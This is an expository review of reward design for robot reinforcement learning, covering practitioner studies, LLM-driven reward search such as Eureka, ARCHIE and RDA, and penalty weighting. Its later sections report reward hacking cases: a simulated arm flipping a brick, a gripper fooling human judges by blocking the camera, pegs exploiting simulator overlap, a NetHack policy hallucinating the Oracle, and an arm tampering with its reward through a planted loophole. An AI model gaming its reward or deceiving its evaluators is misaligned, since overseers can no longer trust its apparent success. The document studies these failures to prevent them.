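Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) returned to Hungry Thirsty in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* to test whether practitioners could recognise a good reward. Eleven practitioners repeatedly chose between two rewards, mostly drawn from the earlier sessions or rescaled versions of them. Given the numbers in each reward and a ranked set of 12 example episodes, they chose the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When they also saw a score for how closely each reward's ranking of the episodes matched the given ranking, they chose correctly 93% of the time.

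The score compares total returns over whole episodes, which many participants in the earlier study had neglected to calculate. But it needs a reliable ranking of episodes. Muslimani and colleagues generated theirs from the task metric, while on a real project someone would have to watch the episodes and rank them.

Other recent studies use robot arms, but ask people for something simpler than reward code. In *Training People to Reward Robots* (Sun, Zhu and Howard, 2025), 20 novices gave numerical rewards to individual movements of a small desktop arm. In the reaching task, the ideal reward depends on the arm's distance from the target and the size of the movement, but not on its direction. A movement towards the target needs no extra reward, even though it is the better movement, because it puts the arm in a better position for later steps.

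Half of the novices practised with the ideal rewards on display. The error in their own rewards fell by 83%, and the arm's error in following the ideal path fell by 89%. On a task they had not practised, their rewards were still 64% more accurate than before training. The arm's path error on that task fell by 70%, which the abstract presents as an effect of the training, but the change was not statistically significant. The group without guidance did not improve significantly on either task.

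People can also compare examples of behaviour instead of assigning numbers. In *CRED* (2026), 25 participants chose between pairs of robot paths, and the researchers ran the inferred rewards on physical robots. Their method of selecting pairs produced more accurate rewards than two alternatives in a navigation task, but clearly beat only one of them in a tabletop task. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a user study in which a physical Franka arm names the feature it is uncertain about before asking for a demonstration.

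Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, propose a procedure for choosing both reward terms and their weights. The designer lists objectives and repeatedly asks why each one matters, until "drive smoothly", for instance, becomes "avoid passenger discomfort". The designer then finds measurable quantities that represent these objectives and removes redundant ones. Finally, a program sets the weights from the designer's choices between pairs of hypothetical outcomes, selecting each pair to rule out about half of the remaining possibilities.

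Asking designers to compare whole outcomes could reveal P25's mistake. If the four numbers in the Hungry Thirsty reward are a, b, c and d, a successful 29-step trip in the far layout earns 9a + 10b + c + 9d, while 29 steps of drinking earn 29b. A designer who prefers the trip therefore needs 9a + c + 9d to be greater than 19b. With P25's numbers, the left side is −0.35 and the right side is 5.7, so a single answer favoring the trip would have ruled out that reward.

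## Automated searches over reward functions

Language models can now write and edit the reward functions in trial-and-error reward design. The systems that use them also test how much the reward matters, because they try many rewards with the same simulator, learning algorithm and settings.

### How Eureka works

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, described the system that much of the later work builds on, and published the final version in 2024. It used GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, and searched for a reward in five steps:

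1. A script extracts the part of the simulator's code that defines the state, such as the positions of the fingertips. GPT-4 receives this code, a short description of the task and some general advice on writing rewards, but not the existing reward.
2. GPT-4 writes 16 reward programs. Some of them don't run, but on every task at least one of the first 16 did.
3. PPO trains one policy with each working program.
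4. The system measures every policy with a task score, for example whether the drawer is open, and keeps the reward whose policy scored highest.
5. GPT-4 receives that reward, along with a record of how the task score and each reward term changed during training, and writes 16 revised versions.

Steps 3 to 5 run for five rounds. Ma and colleagues ran the whole search five times for each task and kept the best result, so one task could require training up to 400 policies.

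The record of separate terms gives GPT-4 some idea of why a reward failed. The prompt instructs GPT-4 to rescale, rewrite or drop any term that hardly changes during training, and to shrink any term that is much larger than the others. When Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4 only the task score, the average result on nine tasks fell by 28.6%.

GPT-4's edits don't always have the intended effect. In one example, a robot hand has to turn an object to a series of target orientations. The first reward had a single term for matching the target, and the policy reached 9.29 targets in a row. GPT-4 then added a penalty for spinning the object too fast, and the count rose to 10.43. But at speeds above 5, the penalty in the code is exp(−10 × (speed − 5)), which is 0.37 at a speed of 5.1 and almost zero at 6. The hand can therefore avoid the penalty by spinning the object faster. Since the search trains only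 one policy per candidate, the higher count could be due to chance, but the search would still have kept the faulty term.

### Comparison with expert rewards

The tests covered 29 simulated tasks. Nine used various robots, including a Franka arm that opens a drawer, and 20 used a pair of Shadow Hands, which are five-fingered robot hands. The researchers who designed the tasks wrote the expert rewards, which came with the benchmarks. Ma and colleagues trained five new policies with each final reward, so a lucky run during the search couldn't inflate the result.

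Eureka's rewards did at least as well as the expert ones on all nine tasks in the first group and on 15 of the 20 two-handed tasks. According to the abstract, Eureka outperformed experts on 83% of tasks. That matches the combined total of 24 out of 29, so the figure seems to include ties.

The abstract also gives an average improvement of 52%, on a scale where 0 is the result of training on the task score alone and 1 is the result with the expert reward. This scale can exaggerate improvements when the expert reward does only slightly better than the task score. If training on the task score opens the drawer 2% of the time, training on the expert reward 7% and training on a new reward 62%, the new reward scores (62 − 2) ÷ (7 − 2) = 12. One Eureka reward for the drawer task scored 11.98. Ma and colleagues limited each task's score to 3 before averaging, so the 52% depends partly on where they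 set the limit.

The benchmarks' PPO settings had been chosen to work well with the expert rewards, which gave those rewards an advantage. This makes Eureka's results more impressive and makes it less likely that its rewards did better only because the algorithm suited them.

Ma and colleagues also trained a simulated Shadow Hand to spin a pen through its fingers for many cycles in a row, a task for which no expert reward existed. The hand first learned to turn the pen to random orientations, then continued training with the same reward on the sequence of orientations that makes up a spin. Policies trained with that reward on only one of the two stages couldn't complete a single cycle.

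### How the generated rewards differ from human ones

To check whether GPT-4 had simply reproduced the expert rewards, Ma and colleagues recorded every step of a training run, computed both rewards for each step and measured their correlation, for the first nine tasks. Most of the generated rewards correlated only weakly with the expert ones, and the correlation tended to be lower on harder tasks. A few correlations were negative, including −0.30 for the drawer reward that scored 11.98.

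That drawer reward has three terms. Two are for bringing the gripper and its fingers to the handle, and each adds at most 1. The third is exp(20 × opening), with the opening in metres. It is 1 when the drawer is closed, 7.4 at 10 cm and about 2,440 at 39 cm, where the task counts as complete. As the drawer opens, this term soon far exceeds the other two. Few engineers would choose such an extreme formula, but it makes opening the drawer worth far more than holding the handle, so the arm has no incentive to stop there.

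Two rewards can have a low correlation and still have the same goal, as potential-based shaping illustrates. The correlations are good evidence that GPT-4 wasn't copying, but they can't show that it found a new principle of reward design.

One of the negative correlations also has a simpler explanation. The first version of the paper, posted in October 2023, includes the code of a reward for turning an object in a Shadow Hand. That reward had a correlation of −0.26 with the expert reward and scored 1.45, compared with the expert's 1. Yet its orientation term can reward an object half a turn from the target as much as one that matches the target exactly. To make the comparison fair, Ma and colleagues added the expert reward's bonus for reaching a target to every Eureka reward on this task and a similar one. That human-written bonus probably accounts for much of the high score.

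### What happens with an equal search budget

Eureka could try up to 400 rewards per task and keep the best. Each expert reward was a single finished program, and its author may have tried far fewer versions or cared about things the task score leaves out.

An automated search could beat an expert by a wide margin just by trying more reward functions, even if its attempts are no better on average. Suppose a designer's attempts lead to an average success rate of 50%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If the rates follow a normal distribution, the best of 16 attempts will reach about 68% on average, and the best of 400 about 80%.

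In Eureka's first round, the best of GPT-4's 16 rewards did worse on average than the expert reward on both groups of tasks. Eureka outperformed the expert reward only after several rounds of revision.

Revising rewards seems to work better than generating more first attempts, since two rounds of 16 rewards gave better results than a single round of 32. Eureka's first round also beat 16 attempts by an older method, in which a language model could only choose from a fixed menu of reward terms. The menu contained many of the expert reward's own terms, so the freedom to combine variables in new ways apparently helped more than having good terms to choose from.

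Ma and colleagues came closest to a fair comparison when they gave Eureka the expert reward as its starting point. On every task tested, the resulting reward outperformed both the expert reward and an ordinary Eureka search. The comparison was still not entirely fair, because each search trained dozens of revised versions before comparing the best one with the original. Ma and colleagues suggest that designers usually know which variables matter but are less good at turning them into a reward. This is consistent with the gridworld study, in which experts often chose the wrong numbers.

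A stricter test would give experts the same task score and 400 training runs. An easier test would have a simple program randomly vary the weights of the expert reward 400 times and keep the best result. Eureka's baselines include neither. In the HEPO experiment, some graduate students quickly beat the benchmark's drawer-opening reward, which hints that experts might also improve on the benchmark's rewards in the first test.

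Lee and colleagues measured the effect of the budget directly in a later system, the Reward Design Agent (RDA). They varied the number of rewards per round on two hard tasks, plugging in a charger and pushing a package with a humanoid. With one reward in each of five rounds, average success was 20%. With two, four and eight per round, it was 51%, 90% and 100%. The smallest budget, five rewards in total, is about as many as participants in the gridworld study tried, so much of the system's advantage comes from training more policies than a person would have the patience for. Even the 20% average was better than the result for the benchmarks' own dense rewards, which had a success rate of zero on both tasks.

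Automated searches over reward functions are practical but take substantial computing time. One RDA search took 20 to 40 hours on an NVIDIA A100 processor for a tabletop task and 240 to 360 hours for a humanoid task. Eureka ran five searches per task, and one search took less than a day on eight A100s.

Only the reward changed between candidates, so the searches support the claim that the reward has a large effect on results. They are much weaker evidence that a language model designs rewards better than an expert with the same number of attempts.

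### Text2Touch and a test on a real hand

*Text2Touch* (Field, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared generated rewards with a human-designed one on a physical robot, a four-fingered Allegro Hand with touch sensors on its fingertips. The hand had to hold an object clear of its palm and rotate it about a chosen axis, with the palm facing up or down.

The human-designed reward came from earlier work on the same task, and Field and colleagues kept that work's training procedure, so only the reward changed. They trained a policy in simulation with full information about the object. Then they trained a second policy to imitate the first using only touch and joint positions and speeds, and ran this second policy on the real hand.

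The search covered five language models and four ways of writing the prompt, with 100 rewards for each combination and 2,000 in total. To save time, each candidate got a short training run of 150 million steps, and only the best reward from each combination got the full 8 billion.

The table gives results for the human reward and for the three generated rewards that Field and colleagues tried on the real hand. The simulation figures are for the policy with full information. Episodes lasted at most 30 seconds and ended early if, for example, the hand dropped the object.

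| Author of the reward | Rotations, simulated | Seconds, simulated | Rotations, real | Seconds, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.92 | 27.2 | 0.99 | 20.0 |
| GPT-4o | 5.46 | 24.4 | 1.18 | 20.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 5.48 | 24.1 | 1.28 | 23.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.26 | 22.9 | 1.37 | 25.1 |

In simulation, the generated rewards led to faster rotation but shorter episodes, as one would expect from a search that selects rewards by the number of rotations. The hand-designed reward led to slower, more careful movement, which may be what its designers wanted.

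The generated rewards did better on both measures on the real hand. Field and colleagues hypothesize that the faster policies had learned to react to small changes in contact. They suggest that this was risky with the simulator's rigid contacts, but that the real sensors' smoother signals let the hand detect a slip and adjust its grip. This would explain why the simulated scores predicted real performance poorly, with DeepSeek's reward ranking last of the three generated rewards in simulation and first on the real hand.

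DeepSeek's reward beat the human one by 38% overall, but nearly all of that advantage came from two of the six combinations of axis and palm direction. In two others, the human reward did slightly better. The real-robot trials are good evidence that a generated reward can work outside simulation, but they cover only one task and one human reward.

The generated rewards were much simpler than the human one. The best used 5 to 12 of the simulator's variables and 24 to 43 lines of code, while the human reward used 66 variables and 111 lines, with several overlapping terms for orientation and smoothness. Engineers often add smoothness terms to protect the hardware, but the simpler rewards did well on this hand.

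People still had to design the prompt carefully, so some of the trial and error moved from the reward to the prompt. With Eureka's original prompt, none of the five language models produced a reward that worked, and the best policy completed 0.18 of a rotation. Field and colleagues let the model choose the size of the success bonus and the penalty for ending early, where Eureka had added a fixed bonus, and they listed the name and type of each of more than 70 variables. With both changes, the best policies from every model completed at least five rotations. Field and colleagues had also tried simpler and more detailed versions of the task description before choosing its wording.

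### ARCHIE and the generated success test

Eureka needs a task score before its search can begin. *Towards Autonomous Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Robotic Manipulation with Large Language Models* (Turcato, Iovino and colleagues, 2025) describes ARCHIE, a system in which GPT-4 writes the success test as well as the reward. A person describes the task and the conditions for success and failure, including details of the geometry, and GPT-4 turns this description into code. ARCHIE then trains a policy with the first reward GPT-4 writes, without any search.

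To make a first attempt more likely to work, Turcato and colleagues fixed one part of the reward in advance. GPT-4 writes the terms that guide the arm, but success always ends the episode and pays

10 × T × max(B, 1)

where T is the maximum number of steps and B is the sum of the positive terms at that moment. With their limit of 1,000 steps, success pays at least 10,000. This is a general remedy for the waiting-arm problem, where holding the cube forever was worth only 100.

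Their proof that success always earns more reward adds up the rewards without discounting, so it doesn't cover every case where rewards are discounted. Suppose the waiting arm has to give up its reward of 1 per step and earn nothing until it finishes. With the same discount factor of 0.99, the value of the 10,000 falls to 100 after about 458 steps, which equals the value of holding forever. If finishing takes longer, the best policy is to keep holding. In their simulator, 458 steps is 4.6 seconds, so this could matter for a slow task.

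Turcato and colleagues tested the formula on three tasks in a two-dimensional simulation. For each task, GPT-4 wrote ten rewards with the formula and ten without it, and the researchers trained ten policies with each. Policies trained on rewards with the formula solved all three tasks consistently, while the others were much less reliable. The prompts were otherwise the same, so this is fairly clear evidence that, without the formula, GPT-4's rewards balanced finishing the task and partial progress poorly.

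The comparison with human design is less informative because the hand-written reward was a weak baseline. On ten simulated tasks for YuMi, a two-armed robot, ARCHIE reached high success rates on most, while the hand-written reward, based only on distance, solved a few, with low success rates. That reward had no term for grasping or for success, and an engineer would normally have improved it after the first failed run. Turcato and colleagues demonstrated some of the tasks on a real YuMi, which followed movements that the policies had produced in simulation.

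Having GPT-4 write both the reward function and the success test also removes a useful check. If both contain the same misinterpretation of the task, the reward will teach the wrong behaviour and the test will accept it.

### RDA and behaviour that a success rate misses

Lee and colleagues designed RDA to evaluate reward functions using images of the robot's behavior. GPT-5 first divides the instruction into subtasks, such as walking to the package and placing both hands on it. After each round of training, it examines images from three episodes per policy and scores each subtask as 0, 0.5 or 1, with a written explanation. The system keeps the reward with the highest average score, and GPT-5 uses the explanations to revise it. RDA's final reward is still ordinary code, whereas other approaches use a reward model to score images during training.

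For comparison, Lee and colleagues ran Eureka with the same language model, instructions and training budget. They measured success with each benchmark's own test. They also used another model, GPT-4.1, to rate from videos how closely the robot followed the instruction, and rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1.

| | RDA | Eureka | Human dense reward | Success signal alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
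| 12 ManiSkill tasks: success | 90% | 87% | 74% | 17% |
| 12 ManiSkill tasks: rating | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.28 |
| 4 HumanoidBench tasks: success | 42% | 52% | 5% | 0% |
| 4 HumanoidBench tasks: rating | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

On HumanoidBench, a set of simulated tasks for a whole humanoid, Eureka did better on success and RDA did better on how the behaviour looked to a model. Each system had selected for the kind of measure it did better on. The human rewards did not come from a search, and the people who wrote them had not seen the task instructions, which Lee and colleagues wrote because the benchmark has none.

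The averages hide large differences between tasks:

| Task | RDA success | RDA rating | Eureka success | Eureka rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand a peg upright | 100% | 1.00 | 100% | 0.46 |
| Push a package to a target | 100% | 0.67 | 95% | 0.29 |
| Plug in a charger | 67% | 1.00 | 0% | 0.33 |
| Throw a basketball into a hoop | 0% | 1.00 | 33% | 0.50 |

The package task shows why success rates aren't enough. The instruction was to stand behind the package, keep contact with it and push it to the target. Eureka's humanoid threw it to the target, and the benchmark counted that as success. The two systems therefore looked equally good by success rate, though only one would be acceptable for a fragile package. The peg task has the same pattern, with perfect success for both systems but very different ratings.

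The ratings are useful for noticing problems such as a thrown package, but they can't replace measuring success. On the basketball task, RDA received a perfect rating even though the robot never passed the success test. The charger policies also received a perfect rating, with a success rate of only 67%. Success there requires the charger to be within 5 mm of its final position, which a model probably can't judge from video.

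Analyzing images of the robot improved the search. Lee and colleagues added RDA's parts to Eureka one at a time and tested them on the charger and package tasks. Continuing from the previous round's best policy raised the average rating from 0.31 to 0.35 and success from 50% to 55%. Adding image analysis raised them to 0.82 and 83%. Dividing the instruction into subtasks then raised success to 100% but hardly changed the rating.

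One of the revisions reduced a specification problem without eliminating it. To discourage the torso-pushing described earlier, GPT-5 multiplied the reward for forward motion by a term for contact with both hands. But the code for that term measures how close each hand is to a point on the back of the package, not whether it touches the package. A hand 10 cm from that point still scores about 0.6. The new reward makes torso-pushing less rewarding, but a robot could still earn much of it by holding its hands near the package while something else does the pushing.

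### What people still have to specify

Automated search is good at fixing rewards that are hard to learn from. If a term has the wrong sign, is far too large or never changes, the policy usually scores badly, so the search discards or revises the reward. A few rounds of training and selection would probably have caught the graduate students' sign errors.

A search can't fix a task score that accepts the wrong behaviour, because the score decides which rewards survive. People had written all of the task scores in Eureka's experiments, and some of them check only part of the task:

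- In the kettle task, the hands should pour water into a bucket. The score checks whether the spout is within 5 cm of the bucket, so a policy can get full marks without tipping the kettle.
- In the pen task, the hands should take the cap off a pen. The score checks whether the cap and the pen are more than 30 cm apart, however they got there.
- In a task with two blocks, the score gives half credit if only the left block reaches its goal but nothing if only the right one does.

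A larger search makes such gaps more dangerous. Suppose that 2% of candidate rewards lead to a policy that passes the test in an unwanted way and scores slightly higher than any proper solution. A search over 16 rewards has a 28% chance of including at least one of them. A search over 400 is almost certain to include at least one, and will then select one of them.

The prompt must also be correct. Eureka's description of a task called DoorCloseInward wrongly states that the robot must open a closed door. Selection can correct a mistake like this if the score is right, because rewards for the wrong action get low scores. ARCHIE lacks this protection because it derives both the reward and the success test from the same description. The prompts also contain a good deal of reward engineering. RDA's prompt instructs the model to keep each term between 0 and 1 and to add a large, one-time reward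 for success, which people had learned to do when designing rewards by hand.

People can supply what the task score leaves out by watching the robot and describing what they want. Ma and colleagues tested this on a simulated humanoid whose task score was its forward speed. Instead of the automatic record, GPT-4 received a person's comments in plain language on how the robot ran. The resulting policy was 26% slower than the one from the automated search (5.58 compared with 7.53), so that search would have rejected it, but 15 of 20 students who saw videos of both preferred it.

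## Reported cases of robots exploiting a reward

Researchers usually mention reward exploits only in passing, in a sentence of a paper or a paragraph of a blog post. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems surprising the people who worked on them. Sixteen of the accounts are new and first-hand, but only one of the 26 is about a robot learning to handle objects.

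Reward hacking can be divided into two overlapping types. In one, the reward is flawed, so a policy can score well without doing what the designer wanted. In the other, the reward may be reasonable, but the training environment has a bug or lacks a constraint, and the policy exploits that to avoid doing the task. For manipulation, it helps to split flawed rewards further into formulas that measure the wrong thing and judges who misread what the robot did.

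### The flipped brick

In the best-known case, Popov and colleagues trained a simulated arm to stack bricks. While designing the reward, they calculated the grasping term from the wrong reference point on the brick, and the arm earned that part of the reward by turning the brick over. They report this failure in part of one sentence and a video. Their published reward counts the brick as grasped while it is at least 3 cm above the table, which they say is possible only if the arm is holding it.

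Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, a post on DeepMind's website, identify the brick's underside as the reference point for measuring height. Turning the brick upside down raises its underside off the table, which counts as a lift if the brick is tall enough.

According to the post, the arm was rewarded for the height of the brick's underside. When a reader on the forum LessWrong asked why the arm hadn't put the upside-down brick on top of the other one, Krakovna replied that the reward was a fixed amount for any height above 3 cm, so flipping the brick on the table earned as much as stacking it, which was harder.

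It isn't clear that the reward as a whole was misspecified. The earlier example gave undiscounted returns under the published weights. The table adds flipping to that example, with made-up but plausible timing.

| Behaviour | Return |
|---|---|
| Lift the brick at step 50 and hold it | 25 |
| Flip the brick at step 20 and leave it | 32.5 |
| Lift the brick at step 50 and stack it at step 60 | 92.5 |

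With these numbers, flipping earns more than lifting because it is quicker, but stacking, the intended behaviour, earns almost three times as much as flipping. The faulty grasping term makes stacking harder to find, because an arm that has flipped the brick must give up a steady reward to turn it back. Krakovna and colleagues blame such behaviour on a misspecified task and not on the learning algorithm, but here an algorithm that explored better might have learned to stack. However, Popov and colleagues don't give the weights they used in the faulty run. If the stacking reward was much smaller, flipping could have been the best policy.

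They don't describe the fix either. Measuring height from the brick's centre would work, since turning the brick over doesn't raise its centre. Krakovna and colleagues suggest defining a stacked brick more fully: its top face is above its bottom face, and its bottom face lines up with the top of the other brick. Each condition rules out one way of exploiting the reward, but the designer has to anticipate that exploit to include the condition.

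Lee and colleagues' two simulated cases from 2026, described earlier, have a similar cause. One humanoid pushed an object with its torso and another threw a package, and the success test checked only where the object ended up.

### The gripper in front of the camera

A policy can exploit a reward even when nobody has written a formula for it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), people compared pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the one that showed better behaviour. A neural network learned to predict these choices by giving every step a reward, and the policy trained on the predicted rewards. The method was partly a response to hand-written rewards that capture the goal only roughly.

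OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the same project, describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but instead placed its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping. Dharna and colleagues' abstract refers to "physical manipulation tasks", but the robot was simulated.

The fault was in what the judges could see. If two clips have total predicted rewards of R₁ and R₂, the network's predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

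exp(R₁) ÷ (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

If people can't tell a fake grasp from a real one and choose each half the time, the network fits their choices best by giving both clips the same total reward. A fake grasp requires no finger control and no contact with the object, so training is likely to find it first. After that, learning a real grasp would not increase the policy's reward.

More comparisons would not have solved this problem, because people watching from a misleading angle would keep making the same mistake. New comparisons can, however, correct a reward network that has misjudged unfamiliar behaviour. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting comparisons throughout training kept policies from exploiting errors in the network. When they collected comparisons only at the start, a policy for the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to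 extremely long rallies.

OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth. The post doesn't explain how the team noticed the fake grasps. Adding a second camera or reading the positions of the gripper and the object directly from the simulator would probably also have worked.

The risk remains when a trained model replaces the human judge. In Lee and colleagues' basketball task, a language model gave a perfect rating to a humanoid that never passed the success test, though nobody showed that the policy was exploiting the model's mistake. *CriticHack* (October 2026) reports a clearer case, in which policies moved the wrong object under a learned visual reward, both in simulation and on a robot.

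### Parts that overlap in simulation

Simulated parts can overlap slightly where real ones would collide, especially when the simulator has to run in real time. In *IndustReal*, Tang, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated Franka arm to insert pegs into holes. They warn that a policy can exploit inaccurate collisions to gain reward and then fail on a real robot. Their holes were 0.5 to 0.6 mm wider than the pegs, so an overlap of 1 mm could let a peg slide in where a real one would jam.

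Their main dense reward doesn't prevent this. The program picks 1,000 points on the peg's surface and measures their distance from the surface of an imaginary copy of the peg in its final position. The reward rises as the distance falls. This is a sensible measure of progress, but it doesn't account for the material around the hole. The simulated physics is supposed to keep the peg out of that material.

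Tang and colleagues added a check that measures the deepest overlap, d, in each episode. If d is more than 1 mm, the program leaves the episode's return out of the policy update. Otherwise, it multiplies the return by

1 − tanh(d ÷ ε)

where ε is a constant that sets how quickly the return shrinks. With ε at 1 mm, for example, an overlap of 0.5 mm would reduce the return by 46%.

Each version of the method was tested in 5,000 simulated trials. Policies trained with both parts of the check succeeded in 84.9% to 87.6% of trials, depending on how much overlap was allowed in a successful insertion. Policies trained with only one part of the check, or with neither, succeeded in at most 40%.

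This is good evidence that the check helped training, but it doesn't show that any policy succeeded by overlapping the parts. Such a policy would have a high success rate when every insertion counted and a much lower one when only clean insertions counted. The policies trained without the check stayed below 40% by either measure. They may have gained partial reward by pressing the peg into the material beside the hole, which would bring it closer to its final position without inserting it, but the success rates can't confirm this.

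The finished policies fully inserted pegs in 76.7% of trials on a physical Franka arm. Most failures came from pegs slipping in the gripper or wedging in the hole.

The example also complicates the distinction between flawed rewards and flawed environments. Dharna and colleagues describe simulated StarCraft II soldiers that left the area where the learned policies controlled them, so the game's own software took over and fought for them. They call this a flaw in the environment because the researchers repaired the environment, but would have called it a flaw in the reward if the researchers had penalised the behaviour instead. By that rule, overlapping parts would count as a reward flaw, because Tang and colleagues changed how returns counted and did not change the physics. But the original error was in the simulated collisions, and a better reward formula for the peg's position would not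 have corrected it.

### Which checks would have caught them

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises engineers to log the real task metric separately from the training reward. If the reward rises and the metric doesn't, the reward may contain a loophole. Logging both would have caught the flipped brick immediately, because the arm was earning reward without stacking anything.

A metric would have detected the gripper's exploit only if it didn't depend on people watching the same video. A metric that checked only the pegs' final position would have counted an insertion made possible by overlap as a success, so the engineer would also need to log the overlap's depth.

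When a policy does something that looks physically impossible, the same text suggests checking whether a scripted policy can reproduce it. For example, an engineer could write a short program that pushes a peg straight down when it is 1 mm out of line with the hole. If the peg goes in, the simulator is at fault, and more training or different reward weights won't make the result realistic.

### How often exploits happen

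The flipped brick proved that an exploit was possible by disproving the assumption that a high reading meant a successful grasp, and it shows other designers what to check. One case can't establish how common such mistakes are, and Popov and colleagues don't say how many reward designs they tried or how many of their networks learned to flip the brick.

Collections of cases can't show how often robots exploit rewards, because they leave out projects where nothing unusual happened. Dharna and colleagues asked researchers for stories about AI surprising its creators, particularly in ways that might seem unsafe. Krakovna and colleagues had about 60 examples in 2020, but no count of the training runs behind them. A few dozen stories could mean that exploits are rare or that most go unreported. Researchers are also more likely to report an exploit that is funny on video than one that makes a robot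 slightly worse at its job, and they can't report exploits they don't notice.

Repeated citations can make the evidence look stronger than it is. OpenAI's 2017 post, DeepMind's 2020 post and Dharna and colleagues' 2026 collection all describe the same observation of the gripper, and the 2026 collection takes its account from OpenAI's post.

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) deliberately added a loophole to a simulated task in which a robot arm had to reach targets. The arm could tamper with its reward by staying in place within a fixed region for several frames, as if holding down a button. Random movement was very unlikely to trigger the loophole, but TD3, a standard learning algorithm, consistently found it if a target happened to appear inside the region.

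The arm therefore reached the exploit by pursuing the intended task. An engineer who tested only targets outside the region could easily have concluded that the reward was safe. The experiment can't show how often engineers leave such loopholes by accident, because the researchers added this one deliberately.

### Whether stronger learners exploit more

Krakovna and colleagues argue that better learning algorithms make accurate rewards more important. If a reward is slightly wrong, a weak algorithm may miss a complicated exploit and learn something close to the intended behaviour, while a strong one finds the exploit.

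In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt tested whether more capable agents exploit flawed rewards more. They varied aspects of capability, including network size and training length, in an Atari game and in simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and blood-sugar control. More capable policies often earned more of the flawed reward and less of the true one. In some cases, the true reward dropped sharply once capability passed a certain level. None of the tasks involved manipulation, so the result is only indirect evidence about robot arms.

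Dharna and colleagues report a similar case in the dungeon game NetHack. A policy trained with help from a language model appeared to reach a character called the Oracle in 40% of attempts, a task on which earlier methods had often failed. It had actually stayed on the first level and eaten a mould that causes hallucinations, which made nearby monsters look like other characters, sometimes including the Oracle. The program that checked for success counted a monster that looked like the Oracle as the real one. Algorithms previously tested in the game had not found this trick, possibly because they explored less effectively.

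But a more skilled policy can also be less likely to exploit a reward. In a Minecraft experiment in the same collection, a policy learned to make items appear in its inventory without crafting them, which earned the reward but left it with no usable tools. A version first trained on recordings of the opening minutes of human games avoided this exploit. Real tools let a player reach larger rewards later, so a policy that can craft them earns more by doing so than by using the exploit.

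A stronger learner probably helps when the reward is only hard to learn from, but not when it is misspecified. It would be more likely to stack the brick under the published weights, but also more likely to hold the cube forever in the waiting-arm example.

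## Reward terms and unintended behaviour on physical robots

A policy can pass every test in simulation and still be unfit to run on a real arm. The six-part cube reward has no term for grip force, motor temperature or whether the arm knocks over a cup on its way to the target. Training does not penalize behaviour that the reward omits. If slamming into the cube saves a few steps, it has a higher return than a gentle approach.

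### Costs that are free in simulation

Discounting future rewards makes training favour speed. In *Learning Gentle Object Manipulation with Curiosity-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Zambelli and colleagues (2019) warn that policies trained only to maximise reward often move fast and hit hard, which wears out the robot and the objects it handles. According to *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty* (2026), reinforcement learning also tends to exploit rapidly alternating commands, which can make a robot jitter and cause a policy to fail outside simulation. In simulation, a motor can reverse direction rapidly without wearing out its gears.

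The reward may also depend on positions that the robot can't measure. In *FORGE* (Noseworthy, Tang and colleagues, 2024), a Franka arm learned in simulation to insert pegs, mesh gears and thread nuts onto bolts. The simulator can check exactly whether a nut is on its thread, but the real arm can't, because a threaded nut and a loose one differ in height by a fraction of a millimetre and the arm's estimate of the bolt's position could be off by 5 mm. Noseworthy and colleagues therefore also trained the policy to predict its own success. When the real arm stopped because it predicted success, the prediction was right every time for pegs but only 74% of the time for nuts.

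The usual remedy for unwritten costs is to write some of them down as penalties:

- Change of action: −w‖aₜ − aₜ₋₁‖², the squared difference between successive commands, which *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) uses for a robot hand.
- Effort: penalties on the size of the action and on work, calculated from motor torque and joint movement. *Tac2Motion* (2025) uses both for a hand that opens lids.
- Excess force: −β × max(0, F − F_limit), which is zero until the contact force F passes a limit. This is the penalty in *FORGE*.
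- Impact: a penalty on the increase in force from one step to the next, which Huang and colleagues use.

An impact penalty does not cover a steady crushing grip, and a force penalty does not cover jitter in mid-air. A speed penalty does not cover an arm that overheats its motors by pushing against a wall without moving.

### How large a penalty should be

Suppose an arm has to move its gripper 50 cm. It chooses an action 20 times a second and has 50 steps. Reaching the goal pays 10 and ends the episode, and every step costs w times the squared speed in metres per second. With a discount factor of 0.99, the returns are:

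| Behaviour | w = 0.01 | w = 0.2 | w = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move at 2 m/s, arrive after 5 steps | 9.31 | 5.59 | −88.51 |
| Move at 0.5 m/s, arrive after 20 steps | 8.13 | 7.27 | −14.58 |
| Move at 0.2 m/s, arrive after 50 steps | 6.03 | 5.73 | −1.85 |
| Stand still | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The smallest weight leaves the violent motion as the best of the four, and the largest makes standing still the best.

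Even with the middle weight, a correct reward can be hard to learn from early in training. At 0.5 m/s, the movement incurs a penalty of 0.91 whether or not it succeeds, while success adds 8.18. Until about one attempt in nine succeeds, the arm gets more reward on average by not moving.

Huang and colleagues gave a simulated Shadow Hand a reward of 1 for pressing a block with more than 5 newtons, roughly the weight of half a kilogram. With this reward alone, the hand learned quickly but hit the block hard. When they added a penalty for impact, it learned to avoid touching anything.

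The published formula gives a penalty of about 5, five times the task reward, for going from no force to 5 N in a single step. Building up to 5 N in steps of about 1 N gives a total penalty of only about 0.6, so a gentle press has a return of about 0.4, which is better than doing nothing. Training failed to find the gentle press because clumsy contact was penalised so heavily.

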